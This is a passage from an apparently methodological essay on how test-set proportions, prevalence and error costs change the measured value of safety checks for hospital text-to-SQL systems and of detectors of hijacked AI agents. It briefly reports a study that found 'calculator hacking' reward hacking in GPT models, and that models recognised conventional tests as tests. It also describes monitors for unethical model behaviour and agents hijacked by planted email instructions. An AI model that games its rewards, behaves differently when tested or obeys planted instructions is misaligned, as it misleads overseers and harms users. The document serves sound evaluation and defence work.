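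The traffic that reaches an output check depends on the model as much as on the users. On the MIMIC-IV database, CodeS-15B wrote correct queries for 24.0% of the sound questions and o4-mini for 72.4%. From the same questions, a check behind CodeS-15B would therefore receive about three wrong queries for every correct one, while a check behind o4-mini would receive mostly correct ones. The ratio also depends on the database. On the smaller MIMIC-III schema, CodeS-15B reached 62.0%. A hospital that replaced its text-to-SQL model would immediately change its natural ratio of correct to wrong queries.

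Filters placed before the check change the mix of questions again. The classifier in Two-Stage recognised all of SCARE's small talk but only 79% of the newly written questions about a plausible column that does not exist. If a hospital screened questions with this classifier first, no small talk would reach a later check. The unanswerable questions that reached it would mostly be the deceptive ones, so unanswerable questions would look rarer and harder in its logs than they are among users.

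Users also adapt to the system. A clinician who learns that it has no addresses will stop asking for them, and one who gets a good answer to a vague question may ask vaguer ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives some evidence of how much such shifts matter between versions of an established product. Using real ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, they had GPT-5.4 continue some that users had begun with the earlier GPT-5.2 and others begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The measured rates of the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The shift could well be larger when a hospital introduces a kind of system its staff have never used.

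Even a very large sample of real conversations covers only some of the traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations but had to leave out users who do not share their data, business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. They state that their rates apply best to the conversations that remained. A hospital's traffic would probably be excluded.

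The share of traffic that counts as ambiguous also depends on how strictly one defines ambiguity. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, discuss the question "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" The years and the start of summer are unspecified, but a sensible system can choose them and explain its choice. "What is the average temperature?" omits the place, which a system has no sensible way to choose. A strict annotator would call both questions ambiguous, and a lenient one only the second. When Gomm and colleagues applied their scheme to 15 benchmarks of questions about data tables, they found that only a small fraction of the questions had a single possible reading. The benchmarks mixed the different kinds of question without labelling them.

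They also found many questions that only someone looking at the table could have asked, because the questions used exact column names or values that users would not know. Such questions are easier to match to the data than real ones. A test set can therefore have unrealistic wording as well as the wrong proportions, and correcting the proportions does not fix the wording.

Measurements of how many queries in real logs are ambiguous are hard to find. Gomm and colleagues cite research on deployed text-to-SQL systems that found a large share of queries to be ambiguous. For clinical questions, the nearest figure is 24.8%, which is how often the system asked for clarification when the 21 healthcare professionals wrote their own questions. That is about ten times the 2.5% assumed above. If the true share were near 25%, a random sample would contain plenty of ambiguous questions, and the argument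 that random samples contain too few cases would apply only to rarer kinds of question.

Klearman and colleagues conclude that for many search systems the natural distribution of queries is not merely unknown but ill-defined, above all before anyone has used the system. They write the overall score as a sum over kinds of query, with each kind's mean score multiplied by its share of the traffic. If a test set has the wrong shares, the resulting error is

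error = sum over kinds of (share in the test − share in the traffic) × mean score for the kind

This formula does not include the number of test cases, so a bigger test with the same wrong shares is no closer to the truth. If the test omits a kind, designers cannot calculate the correction. The mean scores for each kind do not depend on the shares, and Klearman and colleagues argue that designers should measure the mean scores first.

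One group of designers looked for missing kinds of query by starting from the documents instead of the users. They had a language model list the subjects in each document, grouped related subjects into topics, and counted the test queries for each topic. In the medical collection, 26 of the 326 topics had 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. One topic, on immune cells, had 122 documents and one query. The designers then generated new queries for neglected topics, which raised the share of topics with at least one query from 51% to 90%.

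But a topic with many documents may not attract many questions, so this method corrects how well the test set covers the library, not how well it covers user traffic. Dividing queries by topic also separated easy queries from hard ones only slightly. For one search method, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.31 overall and 0.29 within topics. Dividing queries by how widely the relevant documents were scattered across topics, and by how closely the query's subjects matched those of the documents, worked better. The mean score then ranged from 0.25 in the hardest group to 0.62 in the easiest. Designers gain little from equal strata unless the strata differ in a way that affects the check.

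### One hospital poll, many proportions

The hospital questions in SCARE show that a test's proportions may have little to do with users. Many of the questions derive from a poll described in *EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023). The poll collected 1,742 questions from 222 staff at Konyang University Hospital in February 2021. The respondents had not seen the structure of the database, which made their questions more realistic than those of annotators who can see the tables as they write.

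But the researchers had also given the people asking questions examples of what not to ask, including ambiguous questions and ones that require outside knowledge. Most of the unanswerable questions in the results are therefore mistakes by people who were trying to avoid them. The researchers then removed ambiguous wording and added their own variants, which left 174 templates for answerable questions and 56 for unanswerable ones. Unanswerable questions make up 24% of the templates, but this figure doesn't measure their share of user traffic.

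Later test sets drew on the same pool of questions in very different proportions:

| Test set | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| EHRSQL, training questions | none |
| EHRSQL, validation and test questions | 33% |
| 2024 shared task, training questions | 9% |
| 2024 shared task, validation and test questions | 20% |
| TrustSQL | 50% |
| SCARE | 25%, and another 25% ambiguous |

The shares for the 2024 task come from *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024* (Gundabathula and Kolar, 2024), the report of the team that finished second. The organisers, Lee and colleagues, write that every part of the data was 20% unanswerable, but their counts for the training questions (450 of 5,124) agree with the lower figure. The increase came from harder unanswerable questions that the organisers, not hospital staff, added to the validation and test sets only. They added them because other researchers had shown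 that simple filters could catch most of the poll's unanswerable questions.

People can build these proportions into their systems. In the original EHRSQL experiments, the researchers compared rules for deciding when a model was too unsure to answer. Their best rule refused the most uncertain third of the validation questions, because they knew that a third were unanswerable. On the MIMIC-III test questions, this rule achieved an F1 score of 91.4 for recognising answerable questions, compared with 86.5 for a rule that did not use the known share. They describe this result as expected, since the test set had the same proportions. In the 2024 task, the third-place team also set its threshold from the share of unanswerable questions in the validation set.

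A hospital cannot look up in advance what share of its questions will be unanswerable. Suppose that share were only 5% and the hospital still refused the most uncertain third of questions. Of every 1,000 questions, it would refuse about 330, and at most 50 of those could be unanswerable. It would therefore refuse at least 280 of the 950 answerable questions, or 29%.

Other designers choose other ratios. Thakur and colleagues wrote 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones about Minecraft. They report the two groups separately, so the ratio affects only the precision of their main results. A rate near 50% on the 300 unanswerable questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, which an even split of the 1,000 questions would have reduced to about 4. They also allowed at most two questions per passage and ten per page, applying the reasoning behind equal strata on a smaller scale,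 because a few long pages would otherwise have supplied much of the test.

*MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with chatbots that answer from documents, asked annotators to include at least two unanswerable questions in every conversation, so that the benchmark would have enough of them and enough variety. The share of unanswerable questions therefore reflects that instruction and the length of the conversations, and is not an estimate of how often users ask such questions.

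### What only a traffic sample can find

A weakness of all these designs is that somebody has to think of a kind of case before it can have a stratum. Lee and colleagues took SCARE's six categories of ambiguous and unanswerable questions from earlier research and from frequent cases in EHRSQL. None of the six covers questions that assume something false about a patient, such as the insulin question in *EHR-RobustGym*. Adding more cases to each stratum would not show how a check handles a kind of case that nobody had listed.

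Random samples of traffic include such cases without anyone having to foresee them. In the field test of the financial chatbot, the errors that assessors recorded included badly handled attempts to manipulate the chatbot, answers that were too long, and outdated source documents. None of these is among the five types in *K-FinHallu*. Experts inspected 434 flagged responses and confirmed only about half as hallucinations.

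Williams and colleagues make the strongest case for traffic samples. They take conversations from a deployed model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next response. An automated audit then searches the responses for problems that are not yet on the researchers' list. They show that this audit would have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. This was a new form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers reward it during training, and no existing test covered it because nobody had known to look for it.

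The method also predicted changes better than a set of hard prompts, which OpenAI had selected from real conversations because they had caused trouble before. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between versions, the simulated traffic predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts in 7. Models also recognised conventional tests as tests much more often than they did simulated traffic, for which the rate was close to that in real use. For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

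A sample of user traffic has to be very large to capture rare failures. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses by GPT-5.4, so a sample of 4,200, the size of SCARE, would contain one or two instances on average and none almost a quarter of the time. Williams and colleagues could work at a larger scale because language models did the labelling, which removes the 700 hours of human work but adds the labelling model's own errors. Their method could have discovered calculator hacking, but it forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the true rate, apparently because the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough. Williams and colleagues still consider purpose-built tests crucial for dangerous situations that are very unlikely to occur in real traffic.

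## From a balanced score to an estimate for real traffic

A balanced test set gives a success rate for each kind of case. A hospital that knows its traffic mix, or can reasonably guess it, can weight those rates by the mix to estimate how a check will do in use. The estimate can differ greatly from the balanced score, and it can change which of two checks looks better.

### The average over traffic

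The overall success rate is a weighted sum:

traffic average = sum over strata of (share of traffic × success rate in the stratum)

With equal shares, this is the balanced score. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, describes a more general version called the expected cost, which also gives each kind of error its own weight. Ferrer recommends putting the expected shares into the formula rather than dropping or duplicating test cases to match them. Dropping cases wastes data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, first tried discarding attacked sessions until attacks made up only 2% of the test. For one detector, this made the uncertainty interval 2.46 times as wide as keeping every session and reweighting did.

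Reweighting assumes that the check performs the same within each stratum when the shares change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this prior probability shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of cases within each class does not. A hospital's questions may be ambiguous far less often than SCARE's, but the ambiguous ones must be about as hard to recognise. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider the assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the features that a test observes. It is less reliable for questions to a database, because the people asking and their wording may change along with the shares.

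Suppose that 95% of a hospital's questions are sound, 2.5% are ambiguous and 2.5% are unanswerable, and that its text-to-SQL model writes a correct query for 72.4% of the sound questions. That was o4-mini's accuracy on MIMIC-IV, the highest of the seven systems on that database. Sound questions with a correct query then make up 0.95 × 0.724 = 68.8% of the traffic, and sound questions with a wrong query make up 26.2%.

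Lee and colleagues' SCARE paper reports the success rates below for the Two-Stage and Single-Turn checks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The traffic shares are assumptions, and the totals are new calculations.

| Kind of case | Share of traffic | Two-Stage: success rate | Points added | Single-Turn: success rate | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question, correct query | 68.8% | 80.4% | 55.3 | 97.9% | 67.3 |
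| Sound question, wrong query | 26.2% | 42.5% | 11.1 | 49.6% | 13.0 |
| Ambiguous question | 2.5% | 36.4% | 0.9 | 31.6% | 0.8 |
| Unanswerable question | 2.5% | 93.0% | 2.3 | 70.7% | 1.8 |
| Total (before rounding) | 100% | | 69.7 | | 82.9 |

On the balanced split, the two checks scored 63.1% and 62.5%. On this mix, Single-Turn is 13 points ahead, and 12 of those points come from correct queries that only Single-Turn leaves alone. Two-Stage's large advantage on unanswerable questions adds only half a point to its score.

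Passing every query unchanged would be correct for 68.8% of this traffic. Two-Stage does only 0.9 points better, which is within the margin of error of about 1.8 points due to SCARE's sample size, assuming its cases are independent. Ferrer suggests routinely making this kind of comparison by dividing a system's expected cost by that of the best system that always makes the same decision. A result above 1 means that users would be better off without the system. With all errors weighted equally, Two-Stage gets 0.49 on SCARE and 0.97 on the assumed traffic, while Single-Turn gets 0.50 and 0.55.

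The quality of the text-to-SQL model matters as much as the mix of questions. In the next table, 95% of the questions are still sound, and only the share of those with a correct query changes.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Pass everything | Two-Stage | Single-Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0% (CodeS-15B on MIMIC-IV) | 22.8% | 52.3% | 60.7% |
| 72.4% (o4-mini on MIMIC-IV) | 68.8% | 69.7% | 82.9% |
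| 85.9% (o4-mini on MIMIC-III) | 81.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% |

If the model answers more than about 74% of sound questions correctly, using Two-Stage results in fewer correctly handled cases than using no check. These figures hold only if a check is equally good at preserving correct queries and fixing wrong ones whichever model wrote them, and SCARE's queries came from seven systems of very different quality.

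Reweighting can also erase a clear lead. The hybrid check that receives the classifier's verdict as a hint, then verifies its own output and retries, averages 68.9% on the balanced split, more than six points above Single-Turn. On the assumed traffic, it scores 83.2% and Single-Turn scores 82.9%, a difference too small to rank them.

Evaluators may not know the traffic mix in advance. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, says that known class proportions can go into the expected cost, but that knowing them upfront is a strong assumption for a new application. A rough range is sometimes enough. If the text-to-SQL model stays at 72.4% and bad questions divide evenly between ambiguous and unanswerable, Single-Turn has the higher traffic average whenever fewer than about 52% of questions are bad. A hospital confident of being below that figure could choose between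 the two on this measure without knowing its exact mix. Flores and colleagues use the same idea in their scoring method, which averages performance over a plausible range of class balances.

### How often a rejection is right

If the system replies that the database cannot answer a question, the clinician needs to know how likely that is to be true, and the traffic average does not provide that probability. In *Diagnostic tests 2*, Altman and Bland (1994) similarly pointed out that doctors need the probability that a test gives the correct diagnosis, which sensitivity and specificity do not provide.

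That probability is the precision, and a count of cases is enough to derive it. Among N cases, prevalence × N are bad, and the check flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − prevalence) × N cases are good, and it flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Dividing the bad flagged cases by all flagged cases cancels N:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

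*Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same expression from Bayes' theorem. Abbasi and colleagues use it for agent detectors.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, compared the formula with real data from outside AI. Their detector searched the price of a stock-market future for sudden moves, in order to find the times of economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of candidate times and checked the results against official records:

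- On the Federal Reserve's scheduled meeting days, every candidate was a real announcement, and precision was 100%.
- On the first Friday of each month, 82% of candidates were real, and precision was 91%.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, 10.5% were real, and precision was 18.3%.

The formula gives a precision of 17.7% on the third set, whereas averaging the first two results gives 95.5%. Huang and colleagues used the sensitivity they had measured on the third set itself, so this was not a pure forecast. That sensitivity was about 66%, compared with 90% on the meeting days. With 90%, the formula would have given about 23%, so the assumption of fixed behaviour was partly wrong but caused a much smaller error than ignoring prevalence did. The meeting days contained no false candidates, so a test on them alone could not have measured the false-positive rate.

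For SCARE, the formula needs a narrower definition of a flag than before. The published figures do not show how often a check rewrote a query, so a flag here means only a *rejection*, in which the check labels a question "ambiguous" or "unanswerable". A bad case is a question that really is ambiguous or unanswerable, and rejecting it counts as correct even if the check chooses the wrong one of those two labels.

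Lee and colleagues do not report how many rejections each check made, but the number can be calculated from their rates. Multiplying a label's recall by 1,050 gives the number of times it was used correctly, and dividing that by the label's precision gives the total number of times it was used. The number of sound questions rejected can be calculated from coverage.

| Reconstructed for SCARE | Two-Stage | Single-Turn |
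|---|---|---|
| Uses of "ambiguous" | 527 | 393 |
| Uses of "unanswerable" | 1,678 | 883 |
| All rejections | 2,205 | 1,275 |
| Rejected questions that were sound | 430 | 30 |
| Rejected questions that were bad | 1,775 | 1,245 |
| Sensitivity (out of 2,100 bad questions) | 84.5% | 59.3% |
| Precision on the balanced split | 80.5% | 97.6% |

The reconstruction assumes that Lee and colleagues computed each label's precision over all 4,200 cases. For Two-Stage, they can't have counted only the 2,100 bad questions, because its roughly 701 wrong uses of "unanswerable" would then all have been on ambiguous questions. Adding the 382 ambiguous questions that it labelled correctly gives about 1,083, which is more than the 1,050 in the benchmark.

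After reviewing errors by hand, Lee and colleagues wrote that models infrequently mistook ambiguous questions for unanswerable ones. That fits poorly with the reconstructed counts, which are 110 to 140 such errors for Single-Turn and, as calculated earlier, at least 340 for Two-Stage. The remark may describe the integrated methods better than Two-Stage.

The next step is to find the false-positive rates for the assumed traffic. Two-Stage rejected 18.7% of sound questions with a correct query and 22.3% of those with a wrong one. With 72.4% of queries correct, the average is 19.7%. Single-Turn rejected 0.5% and 2.4%, for an average of 1.0%. At a prevalence of 5%, the precision of a rejection is therefore

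- Two-Stage: (0.05 × 0.845) ÷ (0.05 × 0.845 + 0.95 × 0.197) = 18%
- Single-Turn: (0.05 × 0.593) ÷ (0.05 × 0.593 + 0.95 × 0.0102) = 75%

Of every 1,000 questions, 50 would be bad. Two-Stage would reject 42 of them along with 187 sound questions, and Single-Turn would reject 30 along with 10 sound questions. Most of Two-Stage's rejections (187 of 229) would therefore be wrong, although both checks looked trustworthy on the balanced split, where at least four in five of their rejections were right.

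*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, contains a similar case. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives a precision of 12.8% for an ensemble of detectors and 56.5% for a single detector whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times lower. The paper notes that this reverses the practical conclusion from its main results.

The two estimates for SCARE depend very little on the reconstruction. If Two-Stage had rejected only the bad questions that it labelled correctly, its sensitivity would be 65% and its precision would be 15% instead of 18%. The same change would give Single-Turn a precision of 72% instead of 75%. The false-positive rates affect the estimates much more, and they come directly from the published coverage.

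For Single-Turn, though, those rates are based on very few cases. A rejection rate of 0.5% on 1,050 correct queries means about five false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 1.1%, and that uncertainty alone would put the precision anywhere between 68% and 80%.

The number of false alarms also depends on what a rejection is meant to achieve. Of the 187 sound questions that Two-Stage would reject, about 58 had a wrong query. In those cases, the clinician would get a misleading message but not a wrong number. If a rejection counts as correct whenever it stops a query that should not have run, Two-Stage's precision rises from 18% to 44%, and Single-Turn's from 75% to 91%.

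### How much the assumed mix matters

The 5% of bad questions was an assumption, and precision changes considerably with it:

| Bad questions in the traffic | Precision, Two-Stage | Precision, Single-Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 37% |
| 5% | 18% | 75% |
| 20% | 52% | 94% |

The traffic averages change less. With 20% bad questions, Two-Stage handles 68.9% of cases as required and Single-Turn 77.9%, while passing everything handles 57.9%.

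*Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* assumes that a medical test's sensitivity and specificity are reliably known and that only prevalence is highly uncertain. Sensitivity and specificity are rarely known that well for safety checks, but prevalence is still likely to be the largest unknown. For hospital questions, a prevalence of 5% may be too low. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Query Execution*, reviewed the logs of a text-to-SQL system at a major academic medical centre and found that users often ask vague questions, such as "Show me recent labs", which leaves out the type of test and the period.

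If the extra bad questions were mostly ambiguous, sensitivity would change too, because both checks stop a smaller share of ambiguous questions than of unanswerable ones. With four ambiguous questions for every unanswerable one, Two-Stage's sensitivity would fall from 84.5% to between 75% and 79%, and Single-Turn's from 59% to about 50%.

A hospital can also estimate prevalence without labelling its traffic. The share of questions that a check rejects equals the false-positive rate plus prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Rearranged, this gives

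prevalence = (share rejected − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* finds that this kind of correction works well under prior probability shift, because the rates measured in the test remain good estimates. It can still be sensitive to small errors in those rates when bad questions are rare. On the assumed traffic, Two-Stage rejects 22.9% of questions, and the formula recovers the true share of bad questions, 5%. If the hospital used the false-positive rate from the balanced split, 20.5% instead of 19.7%, it would get 3.8%, which is about a quarter too low.

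Estimated shares can also lead a system to answer too many requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports tests of models that sort user requests and decline to answer when they are unsure. When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the traffic, models corrected with the true shares answered 45.5% of requests with a precision of 93.5%. Models corrected with estimated shares answered 68.7%, but their precision dropped to 86.7%.

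Some designers state a prevalence and report precision for it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a language model, assumes a rate of 8%. This is the share of user queries that are malicious, which its designers acknowledge is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. They call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and has a precision of at least 70% at the assumed rate. To qualify, a monitor that misses 25% of bad cases can have a false-positive rate of at most 2.8%. Neither SCARE check would qualify at 8% prevalence. Two-Stage misses few enough bad questions but would have a precision of 27%, while Single-Turn would reach 83% but misses 41%. Readers with different traffic can redo the calculation if the prevalence and either the sensitivity or the miss rate are reported with the precision.

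### What a rejection and a pass are worth

Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, consider likelihood ratios more useful to clinicians than other measures of a test's accuracy. The ratios separate the evidence that a check provides from the prevalence that the hospital brings to it. On the assumed traffic, the ratios for the two checks are

| | Two-Stage | Single-Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0.845 ÷ 0.197 = 4.3 | 0.593 ÷ 0.0102 = 58 |
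| No rejection | 0.155 ÷ 0.803 = 0.19 | 0.407 ÷ 0.990 = 0.41 |

Before the check runs, the odds that a question is bad are 1 to 19. A rejection by Two-Stage raises them to 4.3 to 19, a probability of 18%. A rejection by Single-Turn raises them to 58 to 19, or 75%.

Single-Turn is better at identifying bad questions, but a question that passes Two-Stage is less likely to be bad than one that passes Single-Turn. The probability that a question is bad falls from 5% to 1.0% if Two-Stage does not reject it, and to 2.1% if Single-Turn does not. On the rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a rejection by Two-Stage gives a small increase in the likelihood that a question is bad, and a rejection by Single-Turn gives a "large and often conclusive" one. When the check does not reject a question, the decrease is moderate for Two-Stage and small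 for Single-Turn.

Labels such as "often conclusive" can mislead when bad cases are very rare. Single-Turn's ratio has that label, but if one question in a thousand were bad, a question that Single-Turn rejected would have only a 5.5% chance of being bad.

Likelihood ratios from a balanced test apply to real traffic more reliably than precision does, but they can change too. On the balanced split, the likelihood ratio for a rejection is 41 for Single-Turn and 4.1 for the other check. Single-Turn's ratio rises to 58 on the assumed traffic because a larger share of the sound questions there have correct queries, which it almost never rejects. If only the balance between sound and bad questions had changed, the ratio would have stayed the same.

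Many detectors output a probability, and the same odds calculation applies to them. Suppose a detector trained on data that were half good and half bad gives a case an 80% chance of being bad, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of real cases are bad, the odds become 4 to 19, and the probability falls to 17%. Flores and colleagues include this adjustment in their formula for accuracy after a change in prevalence, so the decision changes with the traffic. The precision formula, by contrast, assumes that the threshold stays where the designers set it. A developer who can raise the threshold may avoid some of the predicted false alarms while missing more bad cases.

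### When catches outweigh false alarms

Whether a precision of 18% is acceptable depends on the consequences. A rejected sound question costs a clinician some time, and perhaps some trust in the system. A missed bad question can produce a wrong number that affects treatment. Let *r* be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed bad question. Rejections do more good than harm if

prevalence × sensitivity > r × (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

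Dividing both sides by the false-positive rate brings in the likelihood ratio for a rejection, and solving for prevalence gives the point at which catches and false alarms balance:

break-even prevalence = r ÷ (r + likelihood ratio)

| Cost of a false alarm | r | Break-even, Two-Stage | Break-even, Single-Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times that of a miss | 5 | 54% | 8.0% |
| The same as a miss | 1 | 19% | 1.7% |
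| A tenth of a miss | 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

With 5% bad questions, Single-Turn's rejections are worthwhile even if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Two-Stage's are not, but they are worthwhile if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit for the same purpose. It is the number of bad cases caught minus the number of false alarms multiplied by an exchange rate like *r*. Ferrer shows that net benefit is the expected cost in a different form, and prefers the normalised cost because a useless system always scores 1.

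The break-even point compares using a check with using none. A hospital more often has to choose among several checks, and then only the differences between them matter. Per 1,000 questions on the assumed traffic, Two-Stage catches about 13 more bad questions than Single-Turn and raises about 177 more false alarms. It is better only if one miss is worse than 14 false alarms. If 20% of questions are bad, the threshold falls to 3 false alarms.

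The hybrid check lies between them. By the same reconstruction, it would catch 38 of the 50 bad questions and reject 31 sound ones. Including it, and the two trivial policies, gives a cheapest option for every view of the costs:

| One missed bad question is as costly as | Cheapest option at 5% bad questions |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 false alarms | No rejections |
| 0.3 to 2.6 false alarms | Single-Turn |
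| 2.6 to 35 false alarms | Hybrid |
| 35 to 98 false alarms | Two-Stage |
| More than 98 false alarms | Reject every question |

The hybrid is the best choice over a wide range, although its traffic average was almost the same as Single-Turn's. At 20% bad questions, all the limits are about a fifth as high, so Two-Stage would be the best choice when one miss counts as much as about 7 to 21 false alarms. The comparison leaves out corrected and damaged queries, which a hospital would also have to weight. It also gives every missed bad question the same weight, from small talk to vague requests.

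### Equal weights as a value judgement

Ferrer shows that the balanced average implies both a traffic mix and a list of costs, even though neither is needed to compute it. An average that gives every class the same weight is the expected cost of a system when the cost of each error is inversely proportional to how common its class is. A hospital that ranked checks by their balanced SCARE score would therefore be assigning specific costs to its errors.

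In the assumed traffic, correct queries are 27.5 times as common as unanswerable questions (68.8% against 2.5%), so the balanced average treats mishandling one unanswerable question as 27.5 times as bad as spoiling one correct query. Failing to fix a wrong query counts 2.6 times as much as spoiling a correct one. Mishandling an ambiguous question counts as much as mishandling an unanswerable one only because both types have the same share of traffic. Some hospitals might accept these weights, but nobody chose them for hospital use.

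The weight that the balanced score implies for each error also changes with the local mix of questions, even when the score stays the same. If 20% of questions were bad, divided evenly between the two kinds, an error on an unanswerable question would count only 5.8 times as much as a spoiled query. Two hospitals with different mixes of questions that both chose Two-Stage for its slightly higher balanced score could therefore be weighing the same mistake very differently.

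*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes a good case for equal weights for a different purpose, evaluating the judges (models or people) that label outputs so that developers can compare how often different language models misbehave. Accuracy, precision and F1 depend on how many bad outputs the test contains, so they can overrate or underrate a judge. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad cases, does not. It also increases with sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which determines how strongly a real difference between models appears in the share of outputs that the judge flags.

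By this standard, Two-Stage tracks how often clinicians ask bad questions better than Single-Turn does. If the true share of bad questions rose by 10 percentage points, Two-Stage's rejections would rise by 6.5 points and Single-Turn's by 5.8. But this standard ignores random variation. When about 5% of questions are bad, Two-Stage's many false alarms make its rejection rate noisier, and Single-Turn would need only about a quarter as many questions to detect the same small change.

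For a check that acts on individual cases, the weights should come from the setting where it will operate. Ferrer advises setting them in consultation with experts in the task, and Flores and colleagues want them to reflect the preferences of the people affected rather than a fixed standard. The organisers of the 2024 competition on hospital questions at least made their weighting explicit by deducting ten points for each harmful answer. Developers can reweight SCARE's results in the same way because Lee and colleagues published the four rates separately. A hospital that had only the balanced average of 63.1% or 62.5% could not replace the built-in weights with its own.

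## How detectors with good benchmark scores perform when failures are rare

In the hospital examples, we assumed that between 1% and 20% of questions were bad. Some failures are probably much rarer. For example, an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a payment service) may read an email with planted instructions and follow them. Nobody knows what share of real sessions ends in such a hijack, but it is probably small. Developers still test their detectors mostly on sets where hijacks are common.

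Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that search the record of an agent's tool calls for hijacks or other anomalies. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None varied that share, and only four of the evaluations reported a measure that covers more than one cut-off. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some studies.

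Security researchers knew of this problem long before language models. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson published *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Abbasi and colleagues cite it for the point that when attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate makes most alerts false. For example, if one session in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions raises about 100 false alerts for each true one. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. *PreAct-Bench* traces it to a 1973 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

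### Which scores change with prevalence

Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 agent sessions generated by a language model. One was a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. Its inputs were the tools an agent called and simple features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. The researchers set its cut-off to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it flagged 77.1% of the attacked sessions and 19.2% of the harmless ones.

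The detector's AUROC was 0.879, so it scored a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. The next table shows how its other scores change with prevalence. The average precision figures are published, and the rest are calculated from the two rates.

| | 50% attacks | 10% attacks | 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Specificity | 80.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
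| Balanced accuracy | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Precision | 80.1% | 30.9% | 7.6% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Average precision | not reported | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one class, so prevalence does not affect them or their average, balanced accuracy. It does not affect AUROC either, because AUROC compares one bad case with one good case. The last four measures combine the classes in the proportions found in the test set.

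When 2% of sessions are attacks, the detector flags about 15 of the 20 attacks in every 1,000 sessions, along with 188 harmless sessions. That is 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than on the balanced set.

Accuracy changes so little here because it equals prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity, and this detector's sensitivity and specificity are similar. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with both at 60%. When the share of positive cases falls from a half to a quarter, precision drops from 60% to 33% and accuracy stays at 60%. They list accuracy among the measures that did not change, but it stayed the same only because sensitivity and specificity are equal in their example. A detector that never flags anything, by contrast, becomes more accurate as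 the share of good cases rises.

### Average precision at a stated prevalence

Many detectors output a score instead of a verdict, and the developer sets the cut-off above which a score triggers an alert. Average precision summarises performance across all cut-offs. To calculate it, the evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step, records the precision each time the detector catches another bad case, and averages these values. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A detector that scores cases at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced set but very good when 2% of cases are bad.

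Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, make such values comparable by calculating them for a chosen reference prevalence. They give each false alarm a weight:

calibrated precision = caught ÷ (caught + weight × false alarms)

weight = (test prevalence ÷ (1 − test prevalence)) × ((1 − reference prevalence) ÷ reference prevalence)

The AgentDrift test set has 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions. The logistic regression caught about 641 of the attacks and raised about 158 false alarms. At a reference prevalence of 2%, harmless sessions outnumber attacks 49 to 1, so each false alarm in this nearly balanced set counts as about 49. The calibrated precision is therefore 641 ÷ (641 + 49 × 158), or 7.6%, which agrees with the precision formula in the previous section. Repeating the calculation at every cut-off and averaging the results gives calibrated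 average precision.

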